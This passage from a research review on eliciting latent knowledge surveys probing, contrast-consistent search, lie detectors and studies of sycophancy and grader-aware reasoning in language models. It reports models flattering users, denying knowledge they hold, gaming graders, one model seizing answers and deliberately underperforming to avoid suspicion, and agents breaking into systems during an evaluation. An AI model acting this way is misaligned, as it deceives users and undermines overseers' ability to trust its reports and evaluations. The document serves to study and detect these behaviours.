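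Burns and colleagues tested one way to make the right feature more salient. Before training a student to predict which ChatGPT responses people preferred, they trained it to predict the text of all the responses, without telling it which ones people preferred. This increased the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites the result as evidence that a model can correct mistaken labels when its earlier training makes the truth look simpler than the mistakes.

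A short rule can also be hard to find. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judge which of two poems was better, using a method that draws on the model's own judgments instead of outside labels. The model did no better than random guessing, since nothing would have led it to connect mentions of the sun with good poetry.

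*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests how methods that train on easy questions, and methods that use no labels, perform when truth competes with another feature. The researchers altered GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adding features unrelated to whether a solution was right. A feature related to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. A feature based on punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and one based on grammatical tense by less than 2. Most methods followed the more salient feature regardless of which one the prompt asked about.

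These results support the pattern that Clymer and colleagues found in 2023, and they make the reuse argument more plausible for models trained on human text. Agreement with a person seems to be one of the features such models learn easily, but it does not follow that they will always agree with a person who is wrong. Most methods still recovered much of the models' knowledge of mathematics, and the students trained by weak supervisors often answered correctly where their supervisors were wrong.

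Most students in these experiments copied some of their supervisors' mistakes and corrected others. If one policy were 2^9,000 times as likely as the other, as in Christiano's invented example, we would expect students to copy either all the mistakes or none beyond the errors they would have made anyway. The results look more like the compromise in which a model keeps its own judgment but adds rules for mistakes that are common and easy to predict. This is only partly reassuring, because the mistakes people find hardest to notice in themselves may be just as regular.

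A more direct test would use human overseers whose mistakes a model could avoid. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task at which pretrained models are much better than people. Five annotators labelled examples consistently, but their labels were only 60 percent accurate on the test set. Researchers could train one model only on examples that people label correctly and another on correct labels for every kind of example. Suppose the first model then made many more mistakes than the second on the examples people get wrong, and its answers matched the people's labels. It would probably have learned to predict people, even though accurate answers fit its training labels equally well.

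## Experiments that read knowledge from inside the model

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes an input. The network itself stays fixed. If φ(x) is the list of activations for a text x, a linear probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b),

where training sets the weights θ and the constant b, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers can read the result as the probability that x is true.

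The experiments in the last section mostly looked at models' answers, which can't show whether a model that answered wrongly still contained the correct information. A probe on the model's activations sometimes can. For example, a model might call a faulty program correct because an engineer would, while a probe still separates faulty programs from sound ones. In that case, the model has the knowledge but doesn't report it. A probe that fails to separate them is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may be missing or the probe may be too simple to detect it.

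A probe is also a very short ELK reporter. If a layer has 4,096 activations, a linear probe on it has 4,097 adjustable numbers, however large the rest of the network is. Where such a probe reliably gives the truth, those numbers are enough for translation, and specifying a person's reasoning from scratch would probably take far more. That would count against the bounded-cost argument for the questions tested. But a language model has already processed the question in English, so the probe doesn't have to supply the meanings of the words. A reporter for a model that predicts camera footage might have to supply them.

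### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without any labels. A model can learn people's errors from their labels, so the researchers relied instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They called the method *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS.

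For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they make two texts. In x⁺ the answer "Yes" follows the question, and in x⁻ the answer "No" does. They record the model's activations for both, then subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. Finally they train the probe to minimize the average over all questions of

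[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalizes low confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 gives 1.13. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers used whichever reading gave the higher test accuracy.

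CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time on ten datasets, averaged over five models. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias toward one answer, were right 67.2 percent of the time. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent.

Burns and colleagues also began the prompt with several questions that had been answered wrongly, to lead the models into giving wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA's activations went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so in that model, at least, the activations still contained information about the correct answers that was missing from its output.

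### Finding a prominent opinion instead

Other people's beliefs can satisfy the negation rule, just as they can satisfy the consistency checks on forecasts. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest has a probe with zero loss. If h is the feature's value, the probe sets p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then (h − h)² = 0, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The feature could be whether the overseers would answer yes, or whether the question has an even number of letters. The theorem shows only that such a probe exists. A linear probe may be unable to express the feature, and which probe training finds depends on inductive bias.

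Their experiments show how easily a probe can detect a feature other than the intended one. They randomly added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. Probes trained without labels on the language model Chinchilla-70B then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer, rather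 than what Alice believed.

Another experiment removed that shortcut by leaving out Alice's opinion on the final text, which the model had to classify by topic. The prompt included examples in which Alice classified short texts correctly unless they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. When the final text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, and the others gave the right one, even though the probes differed only in their random starting weights. Two other label-free methods mostly gave the right answers here.

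One of those methods ignores consistency and uses the direction in which the activations of the two texts differ most from question to question. Its predictions agreed with those of CCS more often than their accuracies alone would explain, which suggests that CCS's results depend mostly on how prominent a feature is. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe identifies truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) acknowledges that once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

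Burns had proposed that if a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, researchers could list them all and then pick out the model's own belief. They might identify it with questions too hard for any person, on which a feature for human opinion should stay near 50 percent while the model's belief is confident. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. The hard-question test also fails where people are confidently wrong. In the SmartVault example, people who watch a faked video feel sure that the diamond is safe.

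*Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns) reports that a later label-free method is competitive with training on human labels, including on questions about common misconceptions. But such methods bring out concepts already salient to the model, as the poetry test in the last section illustrated.

In Farquhar's experiments, a probe for Alice's opinion has the same number of weights as a probe for the topic of a text. Neither policy is simpler by that measure, and which feature the probe learns depends on how strongly the model represents each one.

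### Quirky language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that can answer correctly but give a wrong answer on cue. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". Bob's errors follow rules that a careless person might use. The team trained 96 of these quirky models, one for each combination of eight pretrained models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and twelve sets of questions.

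| Question | What settles the answer when the name is Bob |
|---|---|
| Is this sum right? | Whether it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether it lies east of the prime meridian |
| Is this review positive? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Does the first sentence imply or contradict the second? | Whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |

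The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name, where the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to read either. They then applied the probes to prompts with Bob's name, where the two answers differ.

They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They then calculated the share of the gap recovered, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The floor, which replaces the supervisor's score, is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts. The best kind of probe, an ordinary supervised classifier that read the activations for both possible answers, recovered 89 percent of the gap.

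A stricter test trained probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Developers would face a similar problem, because they would have labels only for cases that people can check and could not trust the model's answers on the rest. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75 percent of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. All seven kinds of probe recovered more than half of the gap on average, and the share was higher for more capable models.

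Probes in the middle layers usually gave the correct answer whatever the model went on to output, but some probes in later layers gave the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe achieved at least 95 percent of the best layer's advantage over guessing. Developers could apply that rule using only trusted examples.

Unlabelled data did not help. When CCS was trained on all the examples, including Bob's, the share it recovered on his hard questions fell from 54 to 15 percent. An advantage of CCS was that its probes rarely followed the model's output. Supervised probes were more accurate but needed a careful choice of layer.

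They also tested a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection. They collected the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, worked out the normal pattern, and measured how far each new case lay from it, without using any examples of false answers. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Detection was worse on the sets of questions where the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob. This suggests that the detector wasn't just noticing the name "Bob", which should have worked equally well on every set.

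Training that could change all of the models' parameters, rather than only a few, lowered the average share recovered only from 56 to 53 percent. This suggests that the models did not keep their knowledge merely because the original training changed few parameters. A more serious limit is that Alice's labels are always right, so a probe that predicted what a well-informed labeller would say would score exactly as well as one that read the model's knowledge. The experiment shows that a model can keep its knowledge while giving a false answer and that a probe can often recover it, but it does not test a probe whose labellers hold false beliefs.

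Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the test on a recurrent network in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* Mallen's models were transformers, which can look back at every earlier word of a text. A recurrent network reads the text in order and keeps only a fixed-size summary of what it has read. The researchers trained eleven quirky versions of the recurrent network Mamba 2.8b and eleven of a similar transformer that had learned from the same text.

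Probes trained on Alice's easy questions scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on Bob's hard ones in Mamba, and between 0.66 and 0.75 in the transformer. Anomaly detection was slightly weaker in Mamba, scoring 0.76 to 0.82 compared with 0.81 to 0.85 in the transformer. On two of the mathematical tasks, the probes did no better than guessing in either network. Paulo and colleagues therefore showed that the finding does not depend on the transformer design, although the two studies share a co-author and most of their code.

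### Models with hidden knowledge

The name Bob cues a model to err, but the models that worry developers would conceal something for longer and without a cue. Researchers now train test models, often called *model organisms*, to hold a secret and deny it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. A model that has learned to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to produce the words without believing them. It isn't lying in either case, so a probe that detects no lie has not failed.

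They therefore trained 13 models whose beliefs are visible in their written reasoning. One believes that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, its written reasoning includes both the fact that it knows and a decision to deny it, and it then replies that it has no information. Another model does badly on mathematics questions in English but performs normally in any other language.

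Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors for language models. One is a language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning, one uses the probabilities the tested model gives to its possible replies, and two are probes on the tested model's activations. The researchers first tried the detectors on 31 openly available models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, which they had prompted to lie about trivia the models could otherwise answer. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

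The results were much worse on the models trained to hide something. The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing would score 0.5. The two detectors taken from earlier work scored 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe, which reads the activations after someone asks the model whether it lied, scored 0.65. The median scores for the corresponding untrained models had been 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that came from prompts. The detector that reads the written reasoning still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had built the models so that their beliefs would appear in that reasoning.

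Perhaps the earlier probe had learned to recognize an instruction to deceive, which these models no longer receive. It also caught fewer lies than first reported. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set its threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent of lies. They also note that Wang and colleagues found that similar probes performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model far less capable than newer ones. Outside researchers can run such tests on commercial models only if the companies give them access to activations.

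Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may still be useful alongside other checks. High-confidence claims, such as a 95 percent probability that a model does not believe it has some goal, are well out of reach.

Lie detection also differs from the problem in ELK. A lie probe is meant to detect signs that a model is knowingly saying something false. A model with the approval-prediction policy might produce the approved answer without ever comparing it with its own belief, in which case the probe would have nothing to detect. A probe for whether the statement is true could still work if the model represents this while it answers.

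Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train language models, called *activation oracles*, to explain another model's activations in words. Friedl and colleagues list this among the methods for predicting what a model believes. An activation oracle closely resembles the reporter in the original ELK report. It can express much more than a linear probe, so it is also more able to learn something other than translation, including how people would answer.

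### How a probe can learn to predict approval

A probe trained on human labels faces the same two policies as the model it reads. Suppose the activations contain a feature b for what the model believes and a feature o for what the overseers would say, each equal to +1 for "true" and −1 for "false". Let their directions be perpendicular and their strengths be s_b and s_o. A linear probe then gives the score

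w_b s_b b + w_o s_o o,

where w_b and w_o are its weights on the two features. On a checkable question with a correct label, b = o whenever the model also knows the answer. The score is then (w_b s_b + w_o s_o) b, so the labels constrain only the sum in brackets and leave open how the two features share it.

The training method determines how much each feature contributes to the probe's score. Many methods penalize large weights, and the smallest weights that reach a given sum are proportional to the features' strengths, so the two features contribute in the ratio s_b² to s_o², where s_b is the strength of the model's belief and s_o that of the overseers' answer. If the overseers' answer is represented twice as strongly as the belief, it supplies four-fifths of the score. On every question where the two differ, the probe outputs whichever is represented more strongly. As with the two policies,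 adding more labels on checkable questions doesn't change the result.

In this simple case, prominence has the same role as description length in Christiano's argument. It also suggests why success with small models may not carry over to larger ones. A small model may have no clear representation of what overseers would say about a hard question, so s_o is close to zero and there is little the probe could detect in place of the truth. More capable models probably represent both the truth and what overseers would say.

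Strictly, the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not apply to probing, because it covers only training that depends on behaviour. They suggest using methods that read a model's internals to provide feedback. But if a developer trains a model to satisfy a probe, the probe becomes another evaluator, and the model can learn to satisfy it without becoming honest. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to read knowledge that a model does not reveal, and includes a model trained to evade that method. It recommends using the reading as one signal in an audit alongside other checks.

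### Evidence that a probe tracks belief

Accuracy on questions that people can answer is weak evidence, because either policy would produce it. Researchers need cases where the model's belief differs from what the people who labelled the probe's examples would say. They also need a reason, independent of the probe, to think the model holds that belief.

Researchers usually conclude that a model knows the right answer because it gives that answer under other conditions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes probes for four open models and counts a reply as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and got wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. It also scores each probe on kinds of lie the probe wasn't trained on. This way of identifying lies works only where somebody already knows the right answer.

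Behaviour that depends on the belief is better evidence. The model that writes "allée" has used its belief about the user's gender to do a task, which fits the ELK report's requirement that knowledge help the model achieve a low loss. If a probe trained on other subjects still reads "female" from this model while the model denies knowing, the probe would be tracking something that affects what the model does.

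Cases where the model is wrong are just as informative. If the model believes the user is female but the user is a man, a probe for the model's belief should still read "female". A probe that read "male" would be computing the answer from other information in the activations. Researchers who score probes only on accuracy can't tell these two kinds of probe apart, and most of the experiments above scored probes against the truth.

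Researchers can also change the activations along the probe's direction and see how the model's output changes. If the direction represents the belief that the user is a woman, weakening it should change the French word endings and pronouns the model chooses, along with anything else that depends on the belief. Mallen and colleagues found that probes built from the difference between average activations for true and false examples influenced the models' output far more than two other kinds of probe. But a direction that controls only whether the model says "true" would also change the output, so researchers need to check for effects on tasks that don't ask about the fact.

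A probe can appear to succeed without detecting any knowledge in the model. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million probes at random and found that directions that separate true from false reasonably well are fairly common, so a good probe has to beat the best of many random ones. Farquhar and colleagues added an irrelevant word or a stated opinion to the prompt, which tests whether a probe tracks something more prominent than the truth.

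Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity that these checks reduce but don't remove. To prove that a test model believes something it denies, researchers must already be able to detect the belief, so they can test probes only on models whose lies are detectable in at least one setting. If a model never writes down what it knows, researchers would have to infer it from the model's predictions. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor forecasts that a fake screen will fall next month and reveal an empty pedestal. Suppose also that a probe on its activations had classified the diamond as stolen on the day of the theft, when everyone watching would have said it was safe. The probe's output would then match the predictor's forecast rather than the observers' judgment.

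## Observations of models trained on human approval

In most of the experiments so far, researchers simulated the overseer or built in the flaw they wanted to study. Commercial assistants learn partly from the approval of real people, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a *preference model* or *reward model*, to predict those choices. They then adjust the assistant so that it more often produces responses that the preference model scores highly.

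The truth of an answer affects its score only if it affects what people choose. The theorem on learnable mistakes implies that if raters predictably prefer a certain false answer, a model that maximizes its score has to give that answer. But a model can give false answers that raters approve of without following the approval-prediction policy. It may not know the right answer, training may have rewarded it for flattery, or it may have learned a general habit of agreeing without modelling any overseer.

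### Agreement with users

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user said they liked it or had written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent.

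One of their tests rules out ignorance as an explanation. The researchers chose 15 famous poems, checked that each assistant could name the poet, and then wrote 300 requests for analysis that credited the poems to someone else. The assistants frequently went along with the error, for instance discussing John Donne's "Song" as a work by Sylvia Plath. However, an assistant can accept a user's premise in this way without predicting how anyone will rate the response.

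To find out whether people reward agreement, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a public set of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or how empathetic they were. The researchers then fitted

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is how much raters care about that feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Its influence was modest, since no feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and the data rewarded truthfulness too.

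"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested replies to users who believed one of 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 favoured a persuasive reply that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually favoured a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeable reply 45 percent of the time. Human raters also preferred explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters did not hold these beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so a wish to have their own views confirmed doesn't explain their mistakes. They approved falsehoods they couldn't recognize, which is the problem studied in work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

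Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. In a separate test, picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses from an earlier model made two forms less common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three human preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Training on such data would reward false agreement in particular kinds of conversation, and a model could learn to agree in those without learning to predict approval in general.

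### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes people worse at judging its answers. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and generated an argument for its choice. In the other, a coding model of similar size solved programming problems.

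For the questions, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on the preferences of users of a public chatbot site, and a task-specific one, trained on people's judgments of arguments about such stories. For the programs, they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

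The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students who could program to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups judged output from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that raters approved |
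|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8 to 48.2 percent | 46.7 to 70.2 percent |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9 to 58.5 percent | 41.0 to 65.1 percent |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3 to 45.7 percent | 29.6 to 47.9 percent |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the raters' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3 percent, but raters could easily find fault with it. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained models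 on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled raters far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found a problem with the question-answering results. During training, the code cut each story to a few hundred words, which left too little information to answer about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward models received none of the story. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check its answers, so training could improve only the persuasiveness of its arguments. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model almost always answered with the same letter, A or B.

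Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings or test the other two settings. Wen's team told them that the reward models' limited information was part of the design, because human judges often have limited information too.

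Even if the design was deliberate, the objection matters a great deal here, because a model that has never seen the relevant passage has no best estimate to withhold. Its persuasive wrong answers are therefore not evidence of which policy it follows. Not having seen the passage could also explain why a probe that detects deliberately planted deception did little better than chance on these models. The objection applies less to the programming result, because most of the problem descriptions were complete. But about a third were cut off, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check.

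### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in the widely used ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

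The checks before release failed in a similar way. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. OpenAI had relied on user approval both in training the model and in reviewing it, so an error in that approval could go unnoticed at both points.

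OpenAI's experience is good evidence that people's approval can reward the wrong behaviour at scale. It is weaker evidence about the policy the model had learned. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with and without the new reward. If flattery earned more thumbs-up, training could have made the model flatter everyone more, which doesn't require predicting what a particular person will click.

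### Sycophancy at each stage of training

If a general habit of agreement explains much of this behaviour, it might appear before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with a released copy from each stage of training. The *base* model has only learned to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it to imitate example responses, and preference training comes after that. Yang and colleagues measured how often each copy abandons a correct answer when a user objects, how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and how often it protects the user's self-image when giving personal advice.

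The scores of one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, show how the stages can differ.

| Percentage of sycophantic responses | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

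In all nine comparisons (three models on three tests), the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92 percent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it level or lowered it in the other five. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, so human preferences do not obviously explain that rise either.

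Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's activations that made the model more or less sycophantic, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. The datasets that activated it most strongly were all for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers consider this suggestive evidence, not proof, that those datasets caused the sycophancy.

These results suggest that much of the sycophancy in small models is a learned habit rather than approval prediction. A base model given a biography full of conservative opinions may continue with another conservative opinion because the text makes one likely. Fine-tuning on agreeable examples can then teach an agreeable manner by imitation. Human approval may still have contributed indirectly, since developers sometimes take example responses from models that were trained on ratings. The largest commercial models contain far more information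 about people and about their own training than a model with 8 billion parameters, so they may have learned something different.

### Reasoning about the grader

A model can have a habit of agreeing without thinking about who scores its answers, so reasoning about the scorer is more specific evidence. Newer models write out much of their reasoning before they answer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported on an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 model. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over a period of reinforcement learning that was aimed only at capabilities and included no such tests.

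OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines a broader category of reasoning in the same training run, counting any reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task as the model received it. For example, a model with an impossible coding task reasoned about which hidden tests would run after it submitted its work, and whether they would catch its workaround. Such reasoning became more common on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. In at least one test, the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same during this increase. The model also searched more often for the files of a grader it assumed existed.

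Other developers and outside evaluators have observed similar behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarizes several cases from *system cards*, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In August 2026, METR also reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer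 worked.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert misbehaviour and that adding such awareness reduced it. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on what it expected an evaluator to see.

Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, though, because a model may stop writing about graders but still take them into account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the experimental version of o3 with the released one, which had also received alignment training. In a test where the model could falsify records, the share of samples with reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and the share with misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. They could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for better reasons or had only stopped mentioning the oversight. The same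 doubt applies to Apollo's finding, reported by Forkast in 2026, that 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol showed written awareness of alignment tests, compared with 43 percent from a version of GPT-5.5.

Researchers can partly get around this by examining activations. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was evidently helping the model score well.

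An honest model may also think about its grader, just as a student may read the marking scheme only to find out what an unclear question is asking. In a small sample of ordinary use, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about a grader in about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns and 0.01 percent of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant. To connect this reasoning to approval prediction, researchers need to know whether the model would act differently if the grader wanted something else.

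### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To test this directly, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code, while the company's leadership wants single ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. None of the documents describe AI models following either preference, so the copies can't simply imitate what they have read.

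The researchers then compared how often the two copies used double quotation marks:

gap = rate when the grader wants double and leadership wants single − rate when the grader wants single and leadership wants double.

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows leadership's. The published figures for coding style mostly use a logarithmic version of the gap, which works better for rates near 0 or 100 percent. The opposing preference is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that users want the same thing and adopt it for that reason.

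To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please a grader, one to please users and one to please leadership, then tested whether the gaps would identify whom each model had been trained to please. The gaps did so in nearly all comparisons, except that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four kinds of task.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of o3 from successive points in the same capabilities-focused training run. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether the alternative was users, leadership or an invented European law. This increase was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others. When the grader was not involved, the gaps changed comparatively little.

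Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. An early version of o3 broke it 40 percent of the time when documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 24 percent of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

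Neither ignorance nor a general habit of agreement explains this well. Both copies could use either kind of quotation mark and could keep a promise, and a habit of deferring to authority would not favour the grader over the company's leadership. The researchers also examined whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, or had reasoned for longer and so recalled more of them, and found that neither accounted for the change.

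The experiment shows that the behavior of late versions of o3 in coding tasks depended heavily on what they believed would be rewarded. It does not test whether they would state something false because a human grader believed it, as the approval-prediction policy would when answering questions. The grader in the documents scores code automatically, the choice of quotation marks has no true answer, and keeping a promise is different from reporting a belief. The versions had also received no safety training, so they may behave differently from the o3 that OpenAI released.

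### Why rewarded errors don't settle which policy is simpler

When raters predictably reward false answers, enough training can favour approval prediction even if the accurate-prediction policy is thousands of bits shorter, as the earlier calculation illustrated. We therefore can't infer which policy is simpler from flattery that earned higher ratings. Christiano's reuse argument is about correct labels, where the two policies earn the same reward.

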